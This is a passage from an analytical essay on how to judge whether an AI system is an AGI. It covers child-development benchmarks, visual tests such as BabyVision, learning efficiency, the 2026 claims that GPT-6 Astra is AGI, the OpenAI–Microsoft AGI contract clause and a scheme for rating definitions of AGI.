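Observers could instead say in advance what they would make of a mixed result. Suppose one of them chooses two tests, an unfamiliar game and a month in an unfamiliar job. She thinks that 90 percent of AGIs would pass both, 5 percent only the game, 4 percent only the job and 1 percent neither. For other systems her figures are 5, 45, 5 and 45 percent. If she starts out 20 percent confident, she is committed to the following:

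| Result | Confidence that the system is an AGI |
|---|---|
| Passes both | 82% |
| Passes only the job | 17% |
| Passes only the game | 3% |
| Fails both | 0.6% |

A critic might think she is too hard on a system that masters the game but then loses track of its task at work. The two of them can argue about that now, before either knows how the next model will do.

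## Why infant and child ages do not settle the question

A five-year-old could not run a call center, write a legal brief or get through two hours of questioning by experts on AI, yet hardly anyone doubts that five-year-olds have general intelligence. This suggests a more modest criterion for AGI, that a system can do whatever a child of some age can do. The ages at which children acquire abilities would also provide a ready-made scale, so observers could agree that one system had reached the level of a three-year-old and the next that of a six-year-old. Tests that place a system on such a scale are called developmental benchmarks.

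### From the child machine to the preschool

In his 1950 paper, Turing suggested building a machine like a child's mind and then educating it, rather than trying to program an adult mind. He compared a child's brain to a new notebook, with little mechanism and many blank sheets. He proposed this as a way to build an intelligent machine, but to judge one he kept the imitation game, in which the players are adults.

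In 1908 Alfred Binet and Théodore Simon published a test that grouped tasks by the age at which most children could do them. A child who got as far as the tasks for ten-year-olds had a mental age of ten. William Stern later divided mental age by actual age to get the intelligence quotient, or IQ. The quotient is multiplied by 100, so an eight-year-old who performs like a ten-year-old has an IQ of 125. The formula doesn't work for adults, because their scores stop rising with age. A 40-year-old who did as well as a typical 20-year-old would have an IQ of 50. Modern tests therefore compare people with others of their own age.

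AI researchers took up the idea in *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Bach, Goertzel and colleagues, 2012). One proposed scenario is a preschool where a robot or virtual character plays and learns as small children do. The system has to show mental abilities similar to a child's, but it doesn't have to copy a child's behavior exactly.

A review by the AGI Society lists another proposal, the Piaget-MacGyver Room, which Selmer Bringsjord and John Licato described in 2012. It is named after Jean Piaget, the Swiss psychologist who divided childhood into stages of mental development, and a television hero who improvises gadgets from everyday objects. The system's engineers know in advance which objects are in the room, but not what task the examiner will set with them. Psychologists use the same kinds of objects to find out which of Piaget's stages a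 child has reached. Bringsjord and Licato were most interested in the last stage, which starts at about 11 or 12, when children begin to reason systematically from hypotheses. Much of the test's difficulty comes from surprise, as with Ng's secret work plan, and the test would work as well without any mention of ages.

### A database with a four-year-old's IQ

In *Measuring an Artificial Intelligence System's Performance on a Verbal IQ Test for Young Children*, Ohlsson, Sloan and colleagues (2015) gave an intelligence test designed for young children to ConceptNet 4, a database of common-sense statements with software for drawing connections between them. They wrote short programs to turn the questions into a form the system could process.

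ConceptNet's verbal score was average for a four-year-old and below average for children of five to seven. It did best at defining words and saying how two things are alike, and worst at explaining everyday customs and identifying something from clues. When the clues described a big yellowish-brown cat that lives in Africa and has a mane if it is male, ConceptNet's top five answers were dog, farm, creature, home and cat.

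Ohlsson and colleagues concluded that ConceptNet, a database, did not have the verbal abilities of a four-year-old, regardless of its score. Few people would disagree, since a four-year-old can also hold a conversation and learn new words. If the criterion for AGI had been an average score for age four on this test, ConceptNet would have met it in 2015.

### Tests of false belief

Children usually reach another milestone at about four. In the Sally-Anne test, a doll called Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves. Another doll, Anne, moves it to a box. The child is asked where Sally will look when she returns. Most children under four choose the box, because that is where the marble is. Older children usually choose the basket, which shows that they can keep track of a belief they know to be false. In a 1985 study by Simon Baron-Cohen, Alan Leslie and Uta Frith, 23 of 27 typically developing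 children passed.

Michal Kosinski gave 11 language models written tasks of this kind in *Evaluating large language models in theory of mind tasks* (2024). He wrote 40 new tasks, each with eight versions, and a model had to get all eight right to solve a task. In some versions, the character sees the object being moved, so a model that always names the original place will fail. GPT-4 solved 75 percent of the tasks, about as many as six-year-old children, and the older models solved none. The scoring was strict, since a model that got each version right 96.5 percent of the time, with independent errors, would solve only 75 percent of the tasks.

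Tomer Ullman's *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (2023) found weaknesses in GPT-3.5, an earlier model. In one story, a bag of popcorn is labeled "chocolate", so someone who sees only the label will expect chocolate. When Ullman made the bag transparent, the model still predicted that the character would believe it contained chocolate. Later models cope better with such changes, and in a 2025 study GPT-4 did better than adults on questions with six levels of nested belief. What one person thinks another believes a third knows would be three levels.

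GPT-4 could reason about Sally's marble in a story, a milestone that in a child usually indicates at least the general intelligence of a six-year-old. But it was far behind a child in other ways, scoring zero for on-the-spot reasoning and visual processing on the test battery by Hendrycks and colleagues.

### Models and children look at pictures

Tests with pictures seemed to put models much lower on the scale. *BabyVision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) contains 388 questions that need little language or knowledge. Test-takers find the odd one out among similar shapes, follow a line through a tangle, or count stacked blocks when some are hidden. The researchers gave a 20-question version to 20 children at each of ages 3, 6, 10 and 12, and the full test to 16 adults with university degrees.

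The table gives the full results together with approximate scores on the short version from The Decoder's *Even the best AI models fail at visual tasks toddlers handle easily*. The July figures come from a ProPakistani table and are for models that could write and run Python code as they worked.

| Test-taker | Short version | Full version |
|---|---|---|
| Three-year-olds | about 40% | |
| Six-year-olds | about 65% | |
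| Twelve-year-olds | about 88% | |
| Adults | | 94.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, January 2026 | about 12% | 14.2% |
| GPT-5.2, January 2026 | about 20% | 34.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, January 2026 | about 45% | 49.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 with Python, July 2026 | | 81.2% |
| Kimi K3 with Python, July 2026 | | 85.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with Python, July 2026 | | 88.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 with Python, July 2026 | | 90.5% |

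The headlines about toddlers were somewhat unfair to the models. Three-year-olds failed about 60 percent of the questions, and even adults scored 78 percent on one type, which involved unfolding a cube. The children all came from one school. A system whose true rate is 45 percent could easily score 10 points higher or lower on a different set of 20 questions, so Gemini's place between the three- and six-year-olds is only rough.

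In January the best model scored slightly higher than the three-year-olds. By July the best score was higher than that of the twelve-year-olds, although that model took the longer version of the test and used Python. Models had improved at this kind of question, and code let them examine images in new ways, such as by enlarging part of one. These gains do not mean that AI went through the equivalent of nine years of childhood development in six months.

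AI models still score very low on some other visual tests. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) includes tasks such as counting the separate connected shapes in an image. Claude Fable 5 solved 3.5 percent of 85 problems, and GPT-5.5 did best of the six models tested, with 10.6 percent. Three people averaged 96.1 percent. Fable 5 could therefore be past the age-12 level on one visual test and far below the human average on another.

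The Russian article *Бенчмарк Humanity's Sixth Sense показал* (2026) describes a test of 522 questions about photographs and videos, such as whether a car will fit through a gap or who in a room has unspoken authority. GPT-6 Astra, a model from late 2026, scored 53.6 percent, and people scored 93.1 percent. No children took the test, so the model's score does not correspond to an age.

### The newborn

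A newborn would fail the coffee test, Turing's game and every puzzle in ARC-AGI-3, and score zero on BabyVision. People still don't class newborns with pocket calculators, because they expect a baby to learn so much. The professor in the 2022 dialogue assumed this when he compared PaLM to a rock. One reader of the dialogue concluded that a test for AGI should measure only the capacity to learn, not knowledge or ability, since people start with very little intelligence and gain the rest as they grow up.

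But if the ability to learn later is enough to make a baby generally intelligent, an untrained neural network could qualify too. The network that became GPT-6 Astra could only have produced gibberish before training, yet once trained it could master games it had never seen. Nobody would have called the untrained network an AGI, so something other than future learning must distinguish the baby from it.

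One possible difference is that babies learn partly by themselves, though they also need years of care and teaching, while engineers have to collect a network's data and decide how to train it. A tester could measure how much help and experience each learner needs, but that would be a test of learning, which Chollet's definition already calls for. It would not use the ages at which babies reach milestones.

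The alternative is to say that newborns don't have general intelligence yet. This doesn't diminish their moral importance, which doesn't depend on test scores. But someone then has to specify the later age at which general intelligence begins.

### Which birthday?

Several ages could serve as the threshold for general intelligence. At about nine months, babies look for a toy that someone has hidden under a cloth. They begin to combine words in their second year, understand false beliefs at four, and reach Piaget's last stage at 11 or 12. A case can be made for each age, but it always rests on the ability that appears then. Anyone who chooses four because children then understand false beliefs should test for that understanding directly, and explain why it matters more than language or reasoning.

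A very low threshold would also count some animals as generally intelligent. In an eye-tracking experiment, chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans seemed to anticipate where someone with a false belief would look. Another reader of the dialogue was happy to call apes, dolphins and dogs generally intelligent. That is a reasonable use of the words, but AGI means intelligence as broad as a human's, so matching an ape can't be enough.

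General intelligence has no sharp age boundary, but a tester could avoid the argument about infants by choosing an age at which children clearly have it, such as ten. It would be very hard to deny that a machine with all the abilities of a ten-year-old was an AGI, even if it was no use to an employer.

A standard that requires all the abilities of a ten-year-old is difficult to apply because no current system has exactly those abilities. Some were trained on more legal text than a judge has read but can't reliably follow a line through a maze. For such systems, the tester still has to decide which abilities to include and how many may be missing, as with an adult standard.

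### One number for many abilities

Age and mental age are useful summaries of a child's abilities because those abilities grow together. A parent who hears that a visiting child is six can guess fairly well what the child can read, draw, remember and understand.

Suppose a test has two tasks for each age from 4 to 18, one about words and one about pictures. Everyone starts with a mental age of three and gains half a year for each task passed. A system with an adult's vocabulary and a three-year-old's vision passes all 15 word tasks and none of the picture tasks. Its mental age is 3 + 15 × 0.5, or 10.5 years.

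An observer who knew only this number would expect the system to pass both tasks for each age up to 10 and fail the rest. That would be about right for most children with the same score. But the system passes the eight word tasks for ages 11 to 18 and fails the seven picture tasks for ages 4 to 10, so the observer would be right about 15 of the 30 tasks, no better than chance.

The result also depends on the mix of tasks. If two-thirds of the credit goes to words, the system's mental age rises to 13, and if two-thirds goes to pictures, it falls to 8. A child who was equally advanced at both would get the same result either way. A total score on a battery of tests has a similar fault, but a mental age is worse because "ten and a half" suggests a real child with a whole set of abilities that the system may not have.

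Current systems have such jagged profiles. *LEVANTE-bench* (Tan, Cardinal and colleagues, 2026) compared models with 1,547 children aged 5 to 12 from Colombia, Canada and Germany. The tests covered vocabulary, sentences, mathematics, other people's beliefs, patterns in grids, and mental rotation, which means picking the shape that would match another if it were turned around. Models did well at the language tasks and mathematics, and GPT-5.3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered every mathematics question in the analysis correctly. But in mental rotation, which offers two choices, every model scored close to the 50 percent expected from guessing.

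Even among children, mental age can be misleading because a single number can obscure important differences in ability. The 1985 study of the Sally-Anne test also included 20 autistic children and 14 with Down syndrome. The autistic children had a higher average mental age, but only four of them passed, compared with 12 of the children with Down syndrome.

### What a pass means in a child and in a machine

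Pediatricians pay attention to milestones because of the other abilities that usually come with them. A four-year-old who passes the Sally-Anne test can probably also keep a secret, play hide-and-seek properly and tell a crude lie. A language model may have read hundreds of discussions of the test, so its correct answer could have a different source and come with different abilities.

A fair comparison requires what psychologists call measurement invariance. A test has this property across two groups if members of both groups who have the same amount of the ability being tested are equally likely to give each answer. Otherwise, equal scores may represent different amounts of the ability.

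A simple version of the scoring model used in LEVANTE-bench shows what can go wrong. If θ is a test-taker's ability and δ is a question's difficulty, the chance of a correct answer is

e^(θ − δ) / (1 + e^(θ − δ)).

Suppose that for children, addition has a difficulty of −1 and fractions a difficulty of 1. A child with an ability of 0 will get 73 percent of the additions right and 27 percent of the fractions. Now suppose that a machine also has an ability of 0, but the difficulties are reversed for it. The machine and the child will get the same average score on a test with equal numbers of both. The machine will look far behind if the test has only additions, and far ahead if it has only fractions. How it compares with the child in "arithmetic" therefore depends on the mix of questions.

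Tan and colleagues found that children were better than the models at addition and worse at fractions. Rotating flat shapes was easier for children, while rotating solid ones was easier for models. Within most tasks, questions that were easy for children were only slightly more likely than others to be easy for models. A model and a child with the same score have therefore often answered different questions correctly.

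The same study contains some evidence for the developmental view. In mathematics, sentence understanding and questions about beliefs, the smallest models tended to make the same mistakes as less able children, who were often younger, while larger models' answers were closer to those of more able children. For more capable models, the ranking of the six tasks by difficulty was also closer to the ranking for children. An age scale may therefore have some meaning within those three subjects, but it can't be extended to mental rotation.

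A 2024 test called SimpleToM measured whether models that can identify a character's false belief can also predict what the character will do. In one kind of story, someone picks up a sealed can of chips in a shop, and the chips inside are moldy. Leading models almost always answered correctly that the shopper was unaware of the mold. But when asked whether the shopper would pay for the can or complain about it, GPT-4o was right only 49.5 percent of the time across such stories. Its accuracy rose to 93.5 percent when it was reminded what the character knew and told to reason step by step. A child who can say that the shopper doesn't know about the mold would be expected to predict that she will pay. GPT-4o often failed to make this kind of prediction without help.

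### Eyes, hands and head cameras

The youngest children can't answer questions, so researchers watch their behavior. They show a baby an ordinary event and an impossible one, such as a toy that seems to pass through a wall, and time how long the baby looks at each. Longer looking suggests surprise. *Baby Geniuses* (Oppenheimer, 2026) describes a laboratory in Texas, furnished like an apartment, where nearly 30 cameras film babies and parents at play. Each baby wears a headband with two cameras pointed at the eyes and a third pointed outward.

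The age at which a child seems to gain an ability can depend on how it is measured. Piaget thought babies began to understand that hidden objects still exist at about eight or nine months, when they start to reach for those objects. Chen, Xie and colleagues note that studies of looking put this understanding at three or four months. Brain scans can find abilities even earlier. SciTechDaily's *New Brain Scans Reveal Hidden Intelligence in Babies* (2026) reports on a study that enrolled 130 two-month-olds and showed them pictures of things such as cats, trees and shopping carts. Their brain activity differed between categories, long before they could show by pointing or speaking that they could tell them apart.

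It is unclear which of these ages a machine should match. A language model has no gaze to measure and can't reach for objects, so testers usually turn the baby's task into a written story. This removes most of what was hard for the baby and requires language, which the baby doesn't have. Tan and colleagues point out that most tests of language models' understanding of beliefs use text alone, although children see pictures. For a system that predicts video, testers could treat a large prediction error as the equivalent of surprise, but they would have to show that the error means the same thing as a baby's long look, which is again the problem of invariance.

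Turing partly foresaw this when he allowed that his child machine might have no legs or eyes. He cited Helen Keller, who lost her sight and hearing before she was two, as proof that education needs only some means of two-way communication. A scale based on when babies reach and look would also have placed Keller far too low.

### A missing foundation

The failures still matter. Chen, Xie and colleagues argue that children build language and abstract reasoning on earlier visual skills, and that models have acquired the language and reasoning without the visual skills. In one of their examples, three tangled lines lead from a plastic cup, a newspaper and an apple core to three trash bins. Gemini 3 Pro described the path of each line in words, switched lines at a crossing, and matched the cup and the apple core to each other's bins. A person would have followed the lines by eye and barely needed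 words.

Understanding AI's *Anthropic has caught up to OpenAI in image understanding* makes the case without a theory of childhood. In its June 2026 tests, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 solved many problems that the previous year's models could not, but their geometric reasoning was still about as good as young children's. The article argues that if models improve enormously at mathematics and coding but only slightly at understanding images, the truly general intelligence that companies expect from enough data and computing power may still be far away. This is a good argument because it treats the child's ability as one of many that a general system should have.

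It is harder to show that other abilities depend on the missing skill. In a child they may, but models do advanced mathematics without it, so a machine doesn't need it for that. A machine may well need it to repair a car. Testers could check whether models that follow lines badly also fail at practical tasks that depend on sight.

Some of the failures come from the way software prepares an image for the model. *ResVision* (2026) changes how images are resized and how a model inspects their details. Across four models, it raised accuracy on BabyVision from 44 to 72 percent. The largest gain was in telling similar shapes apart, from 42 to 78 percent. A child who improved that much with new glasses would not have become more intelligent. But accuracy in visual tracking, which includes mazes and tangled lines, rose only from 40 to 51 percent, so image preparation probably doesn't explain all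 the failures there.

Model size matters too. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *Easy for Children, Hard for AI* that five-year-olds scored 96 percent on counting, tracking and spatial tasks, while the best small model scored 52 percent, even after extra training. The result is a fair warning about small models, but it doesn't measure the ability of systems many times larger. The results for GPT-6 Astra are better evidence about those. Researchers who analyzed more than 8,500 wrong answers from 25 models on the test with the car and the gap attributed 94 percent of them to vision and 5 percent to logic.

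### Learning from few examples

Children may be more useful as a standard for how efficiently a system learns than for what it can do. A toddler can recognize a new kind of object after seeing it once or twice, while a language model trains on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. If a ten-year-old has heard 100 million words and a model has trained on 10 trillion, the model's total is 100,000 times as large.

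Chen, Belkin and colleagues, who argued in *Nature* that current models are AGI, don't think slow learning counts against the models. In a passage quoted at Daily Nous, they say that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays just as well as one who took one year.

The philosopher Elisa Freschi replied in the comments that the comparison fails because the gap between infants and models is enormous. She thought the simplest explanation was that a baby recognizes a pattern, while a model learns from the quantity of data. David Duffy agreed that children learn from much less data, but asked whether this means the two kinds of learning can't be compared. Joshua Harris thought it was at least strong evidence that they can't.

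The reply is correct for chess, but general intelligence includes learning new things, so speed of learning is part of it. If the two masters take up a new game and learn it at the same rates as before, one will need a year and the other ten. An employer with a new kind of job to fill next month would have good reason to prefer the faster learner.

A system that trained slowly may learn quickly afterwards, as GPT-6 Astra did in the games of ARC-AGI-3. The amount of text it was trained on doesn't change that result. Slow training is a reason to test how fast a finished system learns, and observers should judge its learning speed by the results of that test.

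Defenders of the models also say that babies don't start from nothing, because evolution has prepared their brains over hundreds of millions of years. On this view, training a model replaces evolution as well as childhood. This is partly right, but babies inherit little information. The human genome has about three billion letters, which would fit into 750 megabytes, and much of it has nothing to do with the brain. Evolution can't have given babies a large store of knowledge, but it may have given them a very good way of learning, which is what many researchers hope to find.

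Some researchers are training models on data like a child's experience to see what they can learn from it. DonanımHaber's *En gelişmiş yapay zeka bile henüz bir bebek kadar zeki değil* describes several attempts. In the BabyLM project, models learned grammar from about as much language as a ten-year-old has encountered. In 2024, researchers trained a model on video from one baby's head camera, and it learned to recognize simple things such as a ball. The newer EgoBabyVLM Challenge uses about a thousand hours of such video, and current methods do worse with this messy footage than researchers had hoped. Joshua Tenenbaum of MIT says today's models are good at finding patterns but don't develop common sense or an understanding of physical and social life the way a baby does.

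These experiments fix the amount of experience and measure what a model learns from it, so they don't have to match a machine to an age. A model that learned as much as a child does from the same data would be a great scientific success, and might be much cheaper to train. But a limit on data would be a strange criterion for AGI, because it would reject a machine that could do every job and learn every new game in minutes if that machine had been trained on too much text.

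## Who gives the verdict when the tests disagree

By September 2026, there were more than a dozen published criteria for AGI. That month, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia both called GPT-6 Astra an AGI without choosing one, and nobody had the authority to rule on whether they were right.

### What Brockman and Huang meant

Brockman came closest to a definition in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded just before the launch. He calls AGI "this blurry thing" and says OpenAI had once expected a moment that everyone would recognize. He cares about whether a system can learn from its users and adapt to their needs, and would accept it doing so through a file of notes as readily as through a change to the model's weights.

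An examiner could test for that. The battery by Hendrycks and colleagues already checks whether a system still follows a stated preference a week later. Astra might well pass with its notes switched on, but Brockman cited no such test.

At the launch, Brockman gave a different reason. He linked the "AGI era" to computer use, meaning Astra's ability to operate ordinary software as a person does, and said that AGI had arrived in bits and pieces (Fortune, 2026). When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he answered that no contract depended on the term any longer and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*. Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* quotes a later post in which Brockman let readers date the new era from "this model, the last one, or the next one". Because that claim does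 not depend on any one model, finding faults in Astra cannot refute it.

Journalists disagreed about which definition of AGI Jensen Huang had in mind. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) reports that he used "generally smarter than humans" and attributes those words to OpenAI's Charter, which refers instead to economically valuable work. Fortune cited the definition about work but changed "most" work to "all".

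Huang, whose company makes the chips that trained Astra, was blunter, writing on X on September 6 that "AGI has arrived". The Next Web notes that he was replying to Chase Lochmiller, whose company built OpenAI's campus in Abilene, Texas, and who had just called the town "the birthplace of AGI". Huang said in his post how many chips OpenAI had used and how many more were coming, but didn't mention a test.

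In March, Huang had told the podcaster Lex Fridman that AGI was the ability to create a $1 billion company. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, points out that this benchmark was missing from the September post. The benchmark was also modest. According to R&D World, Huang had in mind an AI agent whose app goes viral, is briefly worth a billion dollars and then fades. He put the odds of 100,000 such agents building a company like Nvidia at zero.

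Luck could satisfy the March definition. Suppose an agent has 1 chance in 10,000 of producing a hit app. If 100,000 agents try independently, about ten will succeed, and the chance that none does is less than 1 in 20,000. Observers would learn little about the winners' general intelligence, because the agents that failed are just as capable.

Nvidia also had money at stake. It had put $30 billion into OpenAI in February, and it sells more chips with every new training run. This affects how strong Huang's claim is as evidence, though it doesn't make the claim false, as The Next Web acknowledges. If Huang would have written the same post about any impressive model trained on Nvidia's chips, the post shouldn't change an observer's confidence.

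### How researchers answered

Computer scientist Toby Walsh, who doubts there will ever be a single test for AGI, told Information Age he would be amazed if Astra had matched all human cognitive abilities. He offered to eat his hat if nobody could find something trivial that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. Someone probably could, given how badly Astra did on questions about photographs and videos. But one such failure wouldn't show that Astra lacks general intelligence, just as blindness doesn't show that a person lacks it.

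Gary Marcus objected that Huang had given no evidence and no definition, which felt to him like "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat". He also reckoned that Astra met only one or two of the ten tasks in his bet with Miles Brundage. That was still a concession, since he had put the count at approximately zero just before Astra came out.

In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) was quite positive about the model itself. ARC Prize had found that Astra writes down compact symbolic descriptions of the games it plays. Marcus had argued for years that AI needs symbolic models of the world, and he considered this finding a vindication. He wanted to know how robust the ability was, and expected Astra to have many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world.

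Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* agrees that Huang's post sounded more like marketing than measurement, but accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts from the 2025 battery, which he helped write and which compares a system with a well-educated adult, to a list of ten tasks, several of which look more like superintelligence. But Marcus and Brundage published the tasks in December 2024, about ten months before the battery appeared. Forrester is right that the two standards differ, since a system could earn all 100 points on the battery and still be unable to write a prize-worthy novel. Marcus has endorsed both standards, so when he says that a system falls short of AGI, readers need to know which one he is applying.

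### Which system's results count?

The most systematic answer is AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (September 10, 2026), which compares the evidence for Astra with the tests that researchers have proposed over the decades, including Turing's game, the coffee test, the employment test and recent measures of how long a system can work alone.

Only some of the evidence in the comparison comes from direct tests of Astra, so it doesn't divide neatly into passes and failures. The rest, according to Diario TI, consists of estimates and results for earlier systems, and some abilities have no comparable test. The direct results include Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize measured, and a longer list that OpenAI reported itself. Astra scored 97.6 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use, and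 57.2 percent on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, with tools allowed. None of these tests has an agreed threshold for AGI, so someone has to pick one before even a direct result can count as a pass or a failure.

For Turing's imitation game, the Society lists only "prior GPT evidence", meaning results from earlier OpenAI models. It gives the same entry for the Lovelace Test, which Selmer Bringsjord, Paul Bello and David Ferrucci proposed in 2001. To pass that test, a machine must originate something that its designers can't explain by its design. Oddly, this makes the test easier to pass the less the designers understand their machine, and the designers of language models understand little of how they work.

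Within days of Brockman's and Huang's statements, OpenAI also announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. The Society doesn't count the discovery as something Astra can do, because the proof came from an internal model that OpenAI describes as more capable than Astra. Astra formalized and verified the result.

This rule is right for a claim about one system. Suppose a company has three models, and each passes a different third of the tests. The company could truthfully say that its models had passed every test, although none has the breadth that AGI requires. But the rule would be too strict for a claim about a company. Fried reports that Brockman believes OpenAI has reached AGI, and the unreleased model is relevant to that claim.

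An older model's results are slightly better evidence of what Astra can do than a stronger model's results. If GPT-4.5 could pass for human in a five-minute chat, Astra probably can too, because new models usually keep the abilities of old ones. Claude Opus 5 was an exception on one unfamiliar game, where it did worse than its predecessor. A stronger model's success doesn't support the same inference about Astra.

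### The contract that needed an answer

For several years, the rights to OpenAI's technology depended on whether AGI had been achieved, so OpenAI and Microsoft could not leave the question open as most people who argue about AGI can. Willison (2026) traces this condition from the first agreement to the last in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*.

In July 2019, when Microsoft invested in OpenAI, the companies agreed that Microsoft would help sell OpenAI's "pre-AGI technologies". Microsoft's commercial rights would end once AGI existed. The only public definition of AGI was in OpenAI's Charter, which described systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. It didn't specify which work counted, which humans to compare the systems with, or an outside judge. Public accounts indicate that OpenAI would make the initial decision about whether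 AGI had been reached, although it stood to gain from deciding that it had.

In December 2024 The Information reported that a 2023 agreement had used a different criterion. Under it, OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits its earliest investors, including Microsoft, were entitled to, about $100 billion in total.

The $100 billion criterion is absurd as a definition of intelligence, because a very popular but narrow product could meet it, while a machine with the full range of human abilities would earn nothing if its owner gave it away. It makes good sense as a contract term, because it prevented OpenAI from ending Microsoft's rights before its systems could earn enough to pay investors what the company owed them. It also replaced a question about minds with one about money, which accountants know how to answer. The wording still left some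 room for argument, because it covers systems with the *ability* to generate the profits, and someone would have to forecast what a new system could earn.

The third version brought in a judge. OpenAI (2025) announced that October that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI. Several things depended on the panel's decision:

- OpenAI would go on sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI.
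- Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until then or through 2030, whichever came first.
- Microsoft's rights to models and products would last through 2032 in either case, and would include models built after AGI.

The panel protected Microsoft from a premature declaration of AGI, but it could act only after OpenAI had made one. If OpenAI had built an AGI and preferred not to say so, the panel would have had nothing to verify. OpenAI's announcement also did not name the experts or the standard they would apply. In February 2026 the two companies said that the contractual definition of AGI was unchanged, but they did not publish it.

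Two months later, OpenAI and Microsoft removed the condition. Under the terms of April 27, 2026, Microsoft keeps a license through 2032, but other companies can now have one too. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a fixed total. Willison takes that phrase to mean that the AGI clause no longer applies, and The Verge came to the same conclusion. Brockman's remark in September that no contract depended on the term "AGI" supports their reading.

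| Version | How the companies would decide | What they could measure | What they gave up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | OpenAI applies the Charter's definition | Very little, without a list of work or a comparison group | An independent judge |
| 2023, as reported | OpenAI's systems can generate about $100 billion | Profit | Any close link to intelligence |
| October 2025 | A panel verifies OpenAI's declaration | Whether the panel has agreed | A public standard, and any way to detect an AGI that OpenAI hasn't declared |
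| April 2026 | Fixed dates and a cap on payments | The date and the total paid | AGI as a condition |

The two companies had good advice and billions of dollars at stake, and they tried three ways of deciding whether AGI had arrived before settling on fixed dates instead. Their removal of the clause doesn't prove that AGI can't be measured. They have not explained the decision, and they may simply have wanted to know how long the payments would last.

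### Asking investors

Some economists would look to financial markets for a verdict. Investors lose money when they are wrong, so they have a reason to be careful that a chief executive posting on X does not. On the first trading day after Huang's post, shares in CoreWeave, which rents computing power to AI companies, rose 15 percent and Nvidia's fell 2 percent. Those moves are hard to interpret. The analyst Gil Luria told Roytburg that the companies most dependent on OpenAI went up, which might mean only that OpenAI had overtaken its competitors.

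Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, recommends watching real interest rates (interest rates after inflation) instead. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save now, so borrowers have to offer them higher rates. Halperin's rule of thumb is that each extra percentage point of economic growth should add about one point to real rates. If investors believed the heads of AI companies who talk of 10 percent annual growth, real rates would be near 10 percent.

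They are nowhere near that. Real rates have climbed three to four percentage points since 2021, and Halperin attributes part of the rise to spending on data centers. Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi of MIT found that long-term yields fell by more than a tenth of a point on average around major model releases, which Halperin reads as a sign of disappointment.

Investors, though, care about growth, which depends on laws, power supplies and how quickly firms change their habits as well as on what a machine can do. If every government banned AGI from paid work on the day it arrived, interest rates might not move at all. They could also jump because of a war or a large public debt. Interest rates are therefore a reasonable check on claims that AI is about to transform the economy, but a poor test of whether a particular model has general intelligence.

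### Scoring the definitions

If no judge is available, observers can still ask which definitions are fit for a judge to use. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) offers a way to do this by rating a definition high, partial or low on each of five criteria.

1. *Testability.* Does the definition provide a procedure whose result other people could reproduce?
2. *Generality.* Does it require breadth over areas fixed in advance, or success in conditions for which the system was not prepared?
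3. *Autonomy.* Does it state whether the system must set its own goals? A clear yes and a clear no both earn a high rating, and silence earns a low one.
4. *Comparison.* Is it precise about the people or the standard that a system has to match?
5. *Stability.* Does the threshold stay fixed, with a record of any changes, so that old results still mean something?

Aguilera Briones doesn't add up the ratings, because a total would hide where a definition is weak. A separate audit records who wrote the definition, who gains from a verdict, who certifies that a system has met it, whether outsiders can check or appeal, and who may change it. The audit has no score, since a definition isn't false just because its author profits from it. The audit of the contract shows that OpenAI was author, beneficiary and judge in 2019, and that the 2025 panel changed only the role of judge, and only in part.

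The ratings cover five families of definition, each represented by one example.

| Family and example | Testability | Generality | Autonomy | Comparison | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beating people at tasks (a composite) | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| Economic work (OpenAI's Charter) | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Levels of ability (*Levels of AGI*) | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial |
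| Human ability profile (the 2025 battery) | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |
| Learning efficiency (Chollet's definition and ARC-AGI) | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |

A sixth position, which rejects any single threshold, gets a low rating for testability and none for the rest.

Aguilera Briones then applies each family to the common argument that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. The argument succeeds only under the first family, and only if everyone accepts the choice of tasks. It fails under *Levels of AGI*, the battery and Chollet's definition. Under the economic family, it can't be settled without evidence that machines are replacing workers across the economy.

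Much of the argument's appeal comes from the phrase "well-educated adult", which can set two different standards. Under the first family, beating the adult at mathematics and reading is enough, but the battery also requires a system to match the adult's long-term memory, which GPT-5 failed to do. Someone who quotes the phrase while applying the easier standard can make a weak case seem stronger than it is.

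The finding has limits, most of which Aguilera Briones acknowledges. One person chose the definitions, wrote the rules, gave all the ratings and composed the argument under test. The first family's example is a composite of common phrases, not a definition that any specific person has defended, so it is not very surprising that it came out worst. Nobody else has tried the procedure yet. If two people filled in the 25 ratings at random, with the same mix of high, partial and low as in the table, they would agree on about ten. Independent raters would have to agree on many more before anyone could rely on the results.

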